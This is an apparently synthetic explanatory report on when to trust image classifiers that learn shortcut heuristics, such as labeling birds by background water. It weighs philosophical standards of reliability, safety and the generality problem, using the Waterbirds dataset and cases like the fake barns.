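# When to Trust a Learned Model's Heuristics: Usual Accuracy and the Risk of Error in the Case at Hand

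## What a learned heuristic is and why being usually right may not be enough

An image classifier is a program that labels what a photograph shows. Developers give it thousands of photographs that people have labeled, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels match the human labels, so nobody writes its rules by hand. The result is often a rule of thumb that works in most cases and fails in a recognizable few. Whether a person should believe such a rule's answer is a question for both machine learning and epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief.

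A classifier might label a bird "gull" whenever there is water behind it. Gulls spend much of their time near water and warblers mostly don't, so the label is right on most photographs. Someone at a pond then photographs a warbler in the reeds, and the classifier returns "gull". (Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, uses this pair of birds and credits it to Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*.) The person used the classifier because they can't tell a warbler from a gull. If they know only that it gets 95% of photographs right, are they justified in believing that this bird is a gull?

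### Heuristics

The philosopher Timothy Williamson (2023), in *Heuristics*, describes a heuristic as a rule of thumb for solving problems of some type, one that gives answers quickly, with little effort, and reliably enough to be useful. His example is sniffing food to check whether it is still good to eat. Food can go bad without smelling bad, but sniffing is much quicker than sending a sample to a laboratory. People can follow a heuristic without knowing it. Heuristics are also open to defeat, meaning that further information can overturn their answers. For example, we use color contours to judge the shape of a thing by sight. Camouflage exploits this, and touch can sometimes correct the mistake.

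In this report, a heuristic is a quick rule for answering a type of question, which gives the right answer often enough to be useful but not always. A learned heuristic is one that a model acquired in training and that nobody wrote down. Williamson declines to define "heuristic" strictly and leaves open whether a perfectly reliable rule would count.

Williamson discusses at length the persistence heuristic, with the slogan "small changes don't matter". Someone who learned yesterday who the president of Tajikistan is will give the same name today without checking. The rule can fail, since presidents die and resign, but nobody can recheck everything they know every morning. Databases can't either, and Williamson expects artificial intelligence to need the same rule, since much of what a system trained on will eventually go out of date. People suspend the rule when something alerts them to a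 change. If they hear that a friend is going bald fast, they look at his head again. Where no boundary stands out, nothing alerts them, and repeated use of the rule can lead to an absurd conclusion. If removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then after enough removals a single grain is still a heap.

The person at the pond is probably relying on persistence too, reasoning that because the classifier did well on other similar-looking photographs, it should do well on this one.

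Williamson does not become a skeptic because of this. Human vision relies on fallible heuristics that produce illusions, but he thinks it would be melodramatic to conclude that nobody knows anything by looking. Whatever protection from error knowledge requires, he writes, "it is local, not global", so a rule that fails in some cases can still give knowledge in others. *Heuristics in philosophy* (2024), his later article, adds that people who identify the heuristics they rely on may be able to work out where they are most at risk of error.

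That advice also applies to classifiers, with one reservation. Williamson argues that a heuristic shared by nearly all humans has probably survived because it tends to give correct results in normal cases. The gull rule has only had to work on one collection of photographs, so its "normal" cases are whatever that collection happened to contain.

### How training produces such rules

The training data are the labeled examples. For each one, a loss function gives a number that measures how wrong the model's current answer is, and standard training looks for the internal numbers θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

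minimize (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where xᵢ is the i-th photograph, yᵢ its label and n the number of examples. The formula contains no description of a gull. As the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out, the network receives images and labels and nothing about how to get from one to the other, so any feature that lowers the average is fair game.

How far the water alone can lower it is easy to work out from the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built to study this problem. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds (gulls among them) had water behind them and 95% of the landbirds had land. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*,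 list the counts for the training photographs:

| | Land behind | Water behind |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that used only the background, and nothing about the bird, would be right on 4,555 of these 4,795 photographs, or 95%. The 240 photographs it would get wrong have little effect on its average accuracy.

This kind of learned heuristic is a shortcut that uses a feature correlated with the answer but not responsible for it. A rule based on the shape of the bill might also be fallible, but it would use a feature of the bird itself. Sagawa and colleagues call such correlations "misleading heuristics". Makar and colleagues note that networks pick them up even when the object in the foreground would be enough for the best possible performance on the training data. The survey's main explanation is that the shortcut is often easier to learn, or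 that the relevant feature is noisier in the data at hand.

The results from Sagawa and colleagues roughly illustrate this. They measured each model's average accuracy and its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. After a single pass through the training data, their standard model had 93.8% average accuracy on new photographs and 6.7% on the worst combination, which is close to what the pure background rule would score. After 300 passes, it labeled every training photograph correctly, including the exceptions, and reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst combination for new photographs. The extra training taught it something about birds, but a perfect score on the training exceptions and 60% on new ones suggest that it had partly memorized the exceptions, which the survey describes as common in very large networks.

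The accuracy figures that developers publish are normally test accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples kept out of training. Using separate examples guards against plain memorization but does little against shortcuts, because the test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, in the same proportions (the training distribution). If water appears with gulls in the training photographs, it also appears with gulls in the test photographs, and a model that relies on the water scores well on both.

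An input is out of distribution when it comes from a different source than the training data, or from a source where the same things appear with different frequencies. The warbler at the pond may be out of distribution only because landbirds appear in front of water at a different rate there. Waterbirds has 184 landbirds in front of water, so a network trained on it has had examples of the combination. Roder and Schweighofer also tested the harsher case, in which the training data contain no exceptions. The accuracy of standard training then fell from 93.6% to 68.4% on the whole test set, and from 74.9% to 33.4% on the worst combination.

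Some correlations hold in more places than others. Waterbirds live near water, so that correlation is a fact about the world and will hold to some degree in most places where people photograph birds. The survey contrasts it with correlations that come from how someone collected the data, for instance if only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature. A rule that relied on the signature could fail completely on another photographer's pictures.

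Size alone doesn't seem to remove this problem, though results for large general-purpose models are mixed. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored 31.5% on the worst Waterbirds combination, but between 79.6% and 92.4% on a comparable set of tests with dog breeds in front of various landscapes. Roder and Schweighofer attribute the difference partly to the large number of dog pictures in such models' training data. Images that are out of distribution for one model can therefore be in distribution for another. Qwen3-VL, a newer model that takes written instructions, reached 70.6% on the worst Waterbirds combination when told to ignore the background, and did significantly worse without that instruction. Stronger models now exist and may do better.

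### Reliability, safety and the fake barns

Reliability is the share of true beliefs among all those that a method produces over a stated range of cases. It became central to epistemology through Alvin Goldman, who proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. The required share is vague, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts it well above half and allows it to be less than 100%. The idea is convenient for classifiers, because someone who always accepts a model's output will have true beliefs exactly as often as the model is accurate over the cases in question. High reliability can also be easy to achieve. Vandenburgh observes that if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that hardly ever reports it will be highly reliable, whether or not its outputs have anything to do with who is ill.

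Safety is a property of individual beliefs. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. Vandenburgh gives the example of a stopped clock that shows 8:14. Someone glances at it when the time happens to be 8:14 and forms a true belief about the time. Clocks are generally reliable, but the same glance a minute later would have produced a false belief. Philosophers define safety in several ways that don't always agree, but this simple version shows how it differs from reliability.

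Goldman's 1976 fake-barn case shows how a method that is usually accurate can be unreliable in a particular case. A man with good eyesight, who can tell a barn when he sees one, is driving through the countryside. He looks at a building by the road and correctly believes that it is a barn. But without knowing it, he has driven into an area full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns, and he happens to be looking at one of the few real ones. If he had looked at almost any other apparent barn there, he would have formed the same belief and been wrong.

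His method is reliable in the cases people normally meet. His belief is true, and he holds it for a good reason, since he is looking at a real barn and it looks like one. The usual view is that he still doesn't know it is a barn, because he could too easily have been wrong. Someone who thinks he does know has less reason to require safety as well as reliability.

The pond is like the countryside with the barn facades, with warblers over water in place of the facades. But Vandenburgh points out that the bad luck in the barn case comes entirely from the surroundings, whereas the gull classifier itself depends on luck because it responds to the water. If the driver were in an ordinary county, the worry would disappear. If the classifier were used on a stretch of coast where every bird is a gull, all its "gull" labels would be true, but it would still be responding to the water, and it is less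 obvious what to think of the beliefs that people form there.

### The model, the setting and the single output

"Can I trust this model?" can refer to all of the model's uses, its use in one setting (a particular place, population and time), or a single output. The answers can differ, and the pure background rule shows by how much.

The rule is right for 95% of the photographs in the Waterbirds training set. The label "waterbird", which the person at the pond received, is right less often, about 85% of the time, because 1,057 of the 1,241 training photographs with water behind the bird show a waterbird. At a pond where half the birds are landbirds, the same model labels every bird "waterbird" and is right half the time. This is why even philosophers who take reliability as their standard for trusting computers ask for reliability in the context where people use the model, which, as Vandenburgh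 notes, is often lower than accuracy on a curated test set. Conversely, a model with a known weakness may be usable in a setting where that weakness never comes up.

A single "gull" label is either true or false. If the bird in the reeds is a warbler, the person who accepts the label ends up with a false belief, despite the classifier's 95% accuracy. If the bird is a gull, the belief is true, but that doesn't show that they were right to rely on the label. Vandenburgh's test is to keep the background and swap the gull for a warbler. If the classifier would still return "gull", the correct identification was unsafe, much like the driver's belief about his one real barn.

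When a person accepts a classifier's label, they come to believe that there is a gull in front of them, and this belief has to be reliable or safe. Whether the network itself believes anything is a separate question. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) uses the barn facades to ask whether a system's accurate predictions amount to knowledge or only to reliable responses to stimuli. The person at the pond doesn't need to settle that question, because they face the same decision about the bird either way.

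## Choosing between reliability and safety as the standard for trust

Philosophers who write about computers have defended both reliability and safety as the standard for trust. If reliability is the right standard, the person at the pond needs to check that the classifier's 95% applies to photographs like theirs and is high enough. If it is safety, they also need to find out whether this particular "gull" could easily have been wrong.

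### Reliability as a standard for computers

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman started from examples. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization produce beliefs that seem unjustified, while ordinary perception and good reasoning produce beliefs that seem justified. He explained the difference by how reliable the processes are. Good reasoning from false beliefs can easily lead to more false beliefs, so he also required that the beliefs an inference starts from be justified. Accepting a classifier's label usually involves such an inference. The person at the pond reasons from "the classifier returned 'gull'" and "the classifier is usually right here" to "that bird is a gull". If they have no good reason to think the classifier is usually right here, their conclusion isn't justified.

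A process's reliability can depend on what it actually produces, or on what it tends to produce, including in situations that never occur. In the second sense, reliability covers hypothetical cases, as safety does, but averages over them.

Laurence BonJour raised an early objection with the story of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is unjustified, even though a reliable process produced it. Someone who downloads an unknown classifier that happens to be excellent is in a similar position.

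Computational reliabilism, a version of Goldman's theory developed for computers, addresses this by calling for evidence of reliability. Durán and Formanek (2018) proposed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust*. On their account, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable computational process, and should also be able to give reasons for thinking the process reliable. They list four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, which check that the program does what its designers intended and matches the world; robustness analysis, which tests how results hold up under changed assumptions; the record of past successes and failures; and expert knowledge. They don't require anyone to follow the computation step by step, which nobody can do for large programs.

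*Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator". Technical indicators include accuracy and tolerance of changed conditions. Scientific indicators concern the concepts and theories that developers build into a system. Social indicators come from the wider community's scrutiny, such as debate, replication or clinical trials. An unpublished earlier version, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, adds that no single indicator guarantees reliability and that how much each one counts depends on how the system is used.

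Durán's main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to label over 1,850 identity photographs "criminal" or "non-criminal" from facial traits. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which Durán takes to mean that it was right about 95% of the time. The measure is actually the chance that the network ranks a random "criminal" photograph above a random "non-criminal" one, not the share of labels it gets right. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had probably found some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still calls it unreliable because no theory or concept of crime went into it, and because developers can manufacture high accuracy by carefully choosing the data and settings.

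But if the network had kept its accuracy on new faces everywhere, Goldman's simple theory would count beliefs based on it as justified. Durán's definition requires both that the system's outputs be true most of the time and that its developers have built and maintained it in line with the indicators. If the indicators are only evidence of accuracy, enough direct evidence of accuracy could replace them. If they are a separate requirement, Durán's theory requires more than reliability and comes close to Vandenburgh's demand for right answers based on the right features.

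### Rare but serious errors

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of computational science, objected in a 2020 talk that measuring reliability by counting right answers ignores how bad the wrong ones are. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates the objection with a face-recognition program that identifies suspects. One grave misidentification hardly changes the program's success rate, but Humphreys thinks it is reason enough to stop judging the program reliable.

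Durán's historical case is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the format in which the guidance software stored it. Engineers had reused the software module from Ariane 4, where it had worked. Durán treats the failure as a statistically insignificant error with a large effect on trust, but it is insignificant only if the Ariane 4 flights are counted. Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory, and the module failed on its first flight there. A reliabilist could answer Humphreys here just by insisting that reliability be measured over the right range of cases.

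Durán replies that a serious error should change our assessment in different ways depending on its source. If it was a random glitch, which users can check by rerunning the program under similar conditions, they can keep their assessment. If the error recurs, it is probably systematic. If conditions have changed, as when people started wearing surgical masks in front of face-recognition cameras, users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone fixes the program. If a better indicator of reliability becomes available, they should adopt it and revise their beliefs. If nobody thought of the relevant indicator, the community of experts has to step in. He mentions NarxCare, a system that flagged a woman as a drug shopper because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. He admits that these conditions probably won't cover every case, but he suspects Humphreys of expecting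 more than any theory could provide.

Rerunning the program won't help much with learned heuristics. A trained classifier normally returns the same label for the same photograph, so an error that comes from a shortcut will recur. The advice to suspend trust when conditions change is more useful, but it depends on someone noticing the change, and a higher share of landbirds in front of water is hard to notice, unlike masks. Most of Durán's conditions also cover what to do after someone has found a serious error, but the person at the pond has only a label and doesn't know whether it is wrong.

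Humphreys also differs from the defenders of safety in caring about how grave an error is, while they care about how easily it could have happened in the case at hand. For them, a terrible error that could only happen with masked faces needn't count against an identification of someone without a mask.

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises three more difficulties for the theory: whether the properties that lead people to consider a method reliable also justify its results, whether anyone can assess an artifact's reliability without considering its internal features, and how opaque its errors are. The last two matter most for shortcuts, since a record of successes doesn't show which feature produced them.

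Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept part of this criticism and try to repair the theory. They point out that a computer's output leads to a belief only when someone reads it, and what that person concludes depends on what they know. Their example is KIARA, a project that develops robots for hazards such as dirty bombs. If the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may feel certain that there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable process for another.

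Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required share of true beliefs should rise with the moral stakes. They use a well-known pair of cases in which a person remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays and puts off depositing a check. We may say that the person knows the bank will be open if the only risk is a small fine, but that they don't know and ought to check if a mistake would be disastrous. Philosophers dispute whether stakes affect knowledge itself or only what it is sensible to do. On either view, whether a figure like 95% is high enough depends on the stakes.

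Since most users can't assess any of this themselves, Schmidt and Blatt want certifying bodies to do it. Developers would describe to the certifiers their main design choices, the problems they expect and the steps they have taken against them. With this proposal, Schmidt and Blatt partly concede Alvarado's point, because certifiers need some knowledge of how a system works to anticipate its errors.

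### How Sosa, Williamson and Pritchard define safety

The simple version of safety requires that a belief could not easily have been false. It doesn't specify how many errors to allow or which beliefs to consider. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares how the three main defenders of safety answer these questions.

Ernest Sosa states safety as a conditional: if S were to believe p, p would be true. He reads it as covering every nearby case in which S believes p by the same method, so a single such case in which p is false makes the belief unsafe.

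Williamson's condition also allows no errors, but it covers more beliefs. On one of his formulations, if someone knows p on some basis, then in every close case where they believe something similar to p on a similar basis, that belief is true.

Duncan Pritchard's version of safety tolerates a few errors. The belief must still be true in most nearby cases where the person forms it in the same way, and in all of the very close ones. He bases this on an analysis of luck. A person is lucky if a sniper's bullet misses them by a meter, and luckier if it misses by a centimeter, because less would have had to change for it to hit.

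For image labels, it matters a lot which beliefs a safety condition checks for error. Suppose a person correctly believes "that bird is a gull". If a gull could not have been any other kind of bird, this belief is not false in any nearby case, so Sosa's version counts it as safe however the person formed it. But we are worried about mislabeling a different bird that could have been standing there. Williamson's version covers such errors, and Pritchard can extend his to cover them too. The driver among the fake barns raises the same problem, since the barn he is looking at could not have been a facade.

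Williamson doesn't offer safety as a test for finding out who knows what. He thinks we decide which cases are similar partly by considering whether the person knows, and he writes that anyone who tried to apply safety without reference to knowledge "would very likely get it wrong". An evaluator who wants a procedure therefore has to find another way to decide which cases are similar, and can't cite Williamson in support of the result. Sosa later stopped defending this simple safety condition.

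Sensitivity, which Robert Nozick proposed in 1981, is the condition that if p were false, S would not believe p by that method. This is the contrapositive of Sosa's conditional, but the two aren't equivalent, because a conditional about what would have happened can be true when its contrapositive is false. In an example from David Lewis, if Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone. It doesn't follow that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have too, because her absence might have been his reason for going.

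Goldman's example of a faulty thermometer shows that a belief can be sensitive without being safe. Mary takes her temperature with the thermometer, and it happens to give the correct reading of 38°C. Her belief is sensitive because, in the closest case where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it. But in another close case nobody distracts her and she believes a false reading, so her belief is unsafe. The example depends on which case happens to be closest. It shows why someone relying on an instrument would want to consider more than one way it could have misled them.

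### Vandenburgh's argument from trust to knowledge

Vandenburgh uses safety to argue that accuracy is not enough for trust. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To trust a model is to treat its output as enough for belief.
2. People should believe something only if they are in a position to know it.
3. They know it only if their belief is safe.
4. A model can be highly accurate even though some of its correct outputs do not support safe beliefs.

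It follows that a highly accurate model may not deserve trust.

Vandenburgh defines trust more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. He sets aside moral trust, such as confidence in someone's goodwill, and accepts that people sometimes treat an output as one factor among several. A doctor who uses a cancer detector only to decide which slides to examine first does not trust it in his sense, so his conclusion does not apply to her.

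He also says that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Nobody can know something false, so if this standard covered every output, a single mistake would disqualify any model. It makes more sense to apply it to individual outputs, or to a model's outputs in a particular setting.

The claim that belief requires knowledge is the most controversial step. Vandenburgh supports it with the Blue Bus case, a standard example in legal philosophy. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. The company is probably to blame, but few people would think a court should stop there and find it liable. Vandenburgh thinks this is because we need knowledge before we can close an inquiry or act on its result, and market share doesn't give us knowledge of who caused this crash.

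Other explanations are that an error rate of one in five is high for a legal judgment, that it would be easy to look for a witness, and that courts may have their own reasons for wanting evidence about the defendant's conduct. But raising the percentage doesn't remove the puzzle entirely. A lottery ticket is overwhelmingly likely to lose, yet most people would hesitate to say that its holder knows this before hearing the result. They would still advise the holder not to spend the prize money, so high odds can justify a good deal of action without knowledge.

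A defender of reliability can respond by rejecting the claim that belief requires knowledge and settling for high confidence that the evidence supports. The person at the pond would then think "that is probably a gull" and act accordingly. Vandenburgh replies that we shouldn't trust a human informant who tells us things they know 90% of the time and makes up the rest. But the problem may just be that one invention in ten is too many. We might well go on believing someone who made up one statement in a hundred thousand.

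The defender still needs an accuracy figure that applies at the pond, and the classifier's average accuracy elsewhere may not. Dropping the requirement of knowledge only changes the question from whether this output could easily have been wrong to how often outputs like this one are wrong.

Vandenburgh's comparisons also fit some models better than others. The Blue Bus company's market share would be the same whichever bus had caused the crash, and a stopped clock shows 8:14 at every hour. A model that never reports a rare disease resembles both, because its output doesn't depend on the patient. A classifier that uses the background does respond to the photograph, and if the background is water, that indirectly reflects which kind of bird is likely to be there. A closer comparison for this classifier might be a clock that keeps good time indoors and stops in the cold. Whether someone can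 learn the time from it depends on where they are and whether they could easily have been somewhere colder.

The claim that accuracy doesn't guarantee safety is better supported. Vandenburgh describes a model that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays partly from the amount of space above the patient's shoulders, because the positive and negative training images came from different collections. The model might work reasonably well in practice, but for some patients a slightly different position on the machine could have changed the answer. Someone who accepts the rest of his argument should not believe those diagnoses without further checks, even when they are correct.

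### Does knowledge require safety?

Several philosophers have argued that people can know things they could easily have been wrong about. If they are right, Vandenburgh's argument fails even for someone who agrees that belief requires knowledge.

In a 2004 example from Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, a man pours himself a glass of pure water and drinks it, believing that it is pure. The woman next to him has just won the lottery. If she had lost, she would have slipped a tasteless toxin into his glass, and he would still have believed the water was pure. Neta and Rohrbaugh think he knows the water is pure, although he could easily have been wrong.

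Williamson answers that drinking pure water and drinking poisoned water are different bases for belief, even if the drinker can't tell them apart. The error would then have come from a different method, so it wouldn't count against safety. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, for Williamson, seeing a dachshund and seeing a wolf can also count as different bases. By the same reasoning, photographing a gull and photographing a warbler could count as different bases, and the label "gull" would be safe whenever it was true. An evaluator who distinguished methods this finely would never find a true output unsafe.

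In Juan Comesaña's 2005 example, Andy is hosting a Halloween party and posts Judy at a crossroads to direct guests down the left road. Andy doesn't want Michael to come. If Michael appears, Judy is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right road. One guest nearly comes disguised as Michael but changes his mind at the last moment. Judy tells him the party is down the left road, and it is. Comesaña thinks the guest knows where the party is, although he could easily have formed a false belief.

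Pritchard's tolerance for a few errors doesn't obviously help, because the guest came so close to wearing the disguise. The best reply may be to deny that the guest knows. People who think that the driver doesn't know he is looking at a barn have some reason to say the same about the guest, who avoided being misled because of a whim. But this reply is less attractive in more ordinary cases. Suppose that a photographer almost went to the pond but stayed on the coast, where every bird is a gull. It seems odd to distrust the label they got because of a trip they didn't take. An evaluator can avoid this problem by fixing the setting before asking what could easily have happened in it.

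In *Beware of Safety* (2019), Christian Piller objects more generally to safety as a standard. He distinguishes a belief that is safely true from a person who is safe from error, and argues that we should care about being safe from error, which means being able to tell the relevant possibilities apart. A belief can be safely true just because the fact is stable. The "gull" labels on the all-gull coast are safely true in this way, but they would fail a sensitivity test because the classifier would have labeled a warbler "gull" too.

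A defender of safety can reply that it was meant as only one requirement for knowledge, so a safe belief may still fall short in other ways. This is a fair reply about knowledge, and a visitor who only wants to identify this bird on this coast may not need more than a safe belief. But someone who plans to use the classifier elsewhere will want to know whether it can tell birds apart.

John Turri's *Unreliable Knowledge* (2015) is a problem for both standards. He argues that knowledge is a kind of achievement and that achievements can come from unreliable abilities. A baseball player who gets a hit three times in ten doesn't hit reliably, but his hits are still his achievements. If knowledge works the same way, it requires neither reliability nor safety.

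Turri may be right about knowledge, but the argument doesn't show that an unreliable source deserves trust. People consult a classifier to find out something they can't judge for themselves. Everyone can see whether a baseball player got a hit, but the person at the pond can't see which of the classifier's labels are correct. A source that was right three times in ten would therefore be of little use to them, even if its correct answers were achievements of some kind.

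The counterexamples weaken the claim that all knowledge is safe. They are a weaker reason to ignore nearby errors when deciding whether to accept an output without checking it. A user who learns that the same label could easily have been false has a reason to check it, whether or not they would otherwise have known that it was true.

### What an evaluator would have to measure

To measure reliability, an evaluator defines a range of cases, draws a random sample from it and counts the correct outputs. Rare kinds of cases therefore affect the result only in proportion to how often they occur. Under computational reliabilism, evaluators also need records of how developers built and tested the system, and Schmidt and Blatt would add tests with the people who will use it.

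To measure safety, the evaluator looks for errors near the case at hand, including rare ones that a random sample might miss. The definitions differ in what follows from finding one:

| Standard | Cases to test | Effect of a single error |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | A representative sample from a stated range | Lowers the success rate slightly |
| Safety (Sosa) | Nearby cases with the same belief and method | The belief is unsafe |
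| Safety (Williamson) | Nearby cases with similar beliefs on similar bases | The belief is unsafe |
| Safety (Pritchard) | Nearby cases, with the very close ones marked out | The belief is unsafe if the case is very close; otherwise a few errors are acceptable |
| Sensitivity | The closest case in which the belief is false | The belief is insensitive if the person would still hold it |

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs from the pond with 99% accuracy, and all ten errors are warblers in the reeds labeled "gull". If a warbler in the reeds counts as a nearby case, every "gull" label for a bird in the reeds is unsafe on Williamson's version. On Pritchard's version, the label's safety depends on whether that case is very close or merely nearby. An evaluator who uses Pritchard's version should decide this before running the test, because afterwards it would be tempting to count the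 errors as merely nearby, where the standard is more forgiving.

Under the versions that allow no errors, safety is also easier to disprove than to confirm. One nearby error shows that a belief is unsafe, but no number of successes can rule out an error in an untested case. Even 300 independent tests without a mistake are compatible with an error rate of about 1%. The evaluator can only report how hard they searched and what they found.

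They don't have to show that the model ignores every irrelevant feature. Vandenburgh gives a small example in which x and y are each 0 or 1 and the model's task is to report x. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers 1 if z is greater than 0.5. The irrelevant feature y affects the calculation, because z is 1.3 when both are 1 and only 1 when y is 0. But the answer is correct in all four possible cases. If a test shows that a classifier responds to the water behind a bird, the evaluator still has to check whether changing the water, or the bird in front of it, could produce a wrong label.

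Reliability and safety both apply to a method, which the evaluator has to describe before testing it. "This classifier" and "this classifier on distant birds in poor light" can have very different success rates and different nearby errors, even when both describe how the same label was produced.

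## Identifying the method that produced the belief

When the classifier labels the bird at the pond "gull", many descriptions of what the person did are true. They used a neural network, they used this particular classifier, and they used it on a bird with water behind it. If it was getting dark, they also used it on a night-time photograph.

The pure background rule shows how far their success rates can differ. These are its results on the Waterbirds training photographs:

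| Description of the method | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Using the rule | 95% |
| Using it on birds with water behind them | 85% |
| Using it on waterbirds with water behind them | 100% |
| Using it on landbirds with water behind them | 0% |

"Using a neural network" is too broad for the table, since it covers both excellent and useless models. Someone who wants a method that is right nine times in ten would accept a "waterbird" label under the first description and reject it under the second.

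### The generality problem

Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that it is fatal to Goldman's theory. In their example, Smith knows her trees and sees a maple through her window. The events in her eyes and brain that produce her belief happen only once, so it makes no sense to ask how often they lead to the truth. We can only ask that about a type of process, and hers belongs to many types. Vision in general is fairly reliable, and recognizing maples by their leaves is probably more so. Identifying trees behind solid obstructions is generally unreliable, but Smith does that too, because a window pane is a solid obstruction.

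Everyday categories don't determine which type of method counts. For example, a quick glance is enough to know that there is a tree in the yard, but not how many leaves it has.

Conee and Feldman want a general rule for choosing the relevant type of process. They think that without one, "the relevant type of process produces justified beliefs" is as empty as "the suitable type of horse wins races" when we identify the suitable type by looking at the winner. The rule must also lead to plausible verdicts, and it can't introduce a different standard, for instance by sorting beliefs into those with good evidence and those without. They call the prospects for such a rule "worse than bleak".

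People who evaluate models face the same temptation as the person explaining the horse race. After an embarrassing error, a developer can point out that the photograph was unusually dark and that the model does well on normal ones, but nobody asks how dark the photograph was when the model gets it right.

Safety has the same problem. Baker-Hytch (2018), in *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, imagines that Lizzie learns it is raining from her trustworthy roommate Laura, who has just come in from the rain. Lizzie nearly checked her phone instead, where a faulty app was showing last week's forecast. She could easily have formed a false belief about the weather, but it seems wrong to count the app against her belief when she never opened it. We therefore have to limit the nearby cases to those in which she uses the same method.

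But the nearby cases include people less careful than Laura if the believer's method was trusting what people tell her, and not if it was trusting Laura about weather that Laura has just seen. In a passage that Baker-Hytch quotes, Williamson accepts that "the generality problem arises for my safety account".

### Four rules for choosing a description

Defenders of reliabilism have proposed several rules for choosing the right description of the method that produced a belief. They mostly had human perception and reasoning in mind, but the philosopher Stefan Buijsman has worked out what four of these rules imply for someone who simply believes what an AI system outputs.

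Juan Comesaña proposed in 2006 that we describe a method by the belief and the evidence for it. For example, someone at a pond might believe that a bird is a gull because a classifier returned "gull". That description covers every "gull" label, whatever was in the photograph. If the person also knows that the classifier does badly with birds in reeds, their evidence is different, so they are using a different method. A user who doesn't know about this weakness could then be justified in believing a label that a better-informed user wouldn't be justified in believing. This may be a fair judgment of the two users, but neither can use it to work out how likely the label is to be wrong.

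Matheson (2015) argues in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* that Comesaña's rule doesn't solve the problem and leads reliabilism to new wrong verdicts. He thinks the problem remains a reason to prefer evidentialism, which judges a belief by how well the evidence supports it. Bishop argues that some version of the problem affects every plausible theory of justification. An evaluator who measures error rates can't avoid the problem by changing theories, since they still have to choose which cases to count.

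Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, looks to how people ordinarily describe things. Psychologists have found that people shown a kitchen chair tend to call it a chair, rather than a piece of furniture or a kitchen chair. "Chair" is informative without being too specific. Olsson expected people to describe ways of forming beliefs at a similar level, such as "seeing", and therefore to agree about which ones are reliable. Nobody had tested this when he wrote, but in 2013 Martin Jönsson found that people do favor descriptions like "seeing" and "hearing". Buijsman thinks people would describe our case as "the AI told her", without mentioning the background of the photograph.

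Ordinary descriptions of a method become less helpful once someone raises a doubt. Olsson considers John, who sees Susan across a room. Seeing is reliable, but something partly blocks his view, and seeing a partly hidden person is unreliable. Then it turns out that he can see her whole face, so his view is good enough. Olsson takes the verdict from the most specific description anyone has raised, then uses the broadest description that gives the same verdict. For a classifier, the result depends on which descriptions people have thought of. Until someone mentions warblers over water, "using the app" is the only description available. Olsson explains what "reliable" means in ordinary use but doesn't offer the practical test an evaluator needs.

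In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons relies on cognitive psychology instead. He uses "algorithm" to mean a step-by-step procedure for getting from inputs to outputs. For example, looking up the answer in a table, adding repeatedly and using the method learned in school are three algorithms for multiplication. Parameters are psychological variables that systematically affect the processing, such as attention, mood or the contrast of the image on the retina. Two beliefs come from the same type of process if the same algorithm, with the same parameter values, produced both.

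Buijsman argues that Lyons's theory again identifies the method as "using this model". The network performs the same calculation on every photograph, and the user goes through the same steps in accepting each label. The water may affect whether the label is right, but not how the user thinks. Treating the network as part of the process, and the photograph's contrast as one of its parameters, would give narrower descriptions, but it would extend the theory beyond the human psychology on which Lyons bases it.

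James Beebe's proposal from 2004 gives much narrower descriptions. He starts with beliefs that come from the same procedure, applied to the same type of problem by the same kind of mind. He then divides them by every factor that is statistically relevant, which means that it changes the success rate. For a method M and a factor F:

P(true belief | M and F) ≠ P(true belief | M)

The right description is the broadest one that no relevant factor divides further. For the background rule, water is relevant because it lowers the success rate. The kind of bird is also relevant, because it divides the photographs with water into a group where the rule is always right and a group where it is always wrong. No relevant factor divides these two groups further.

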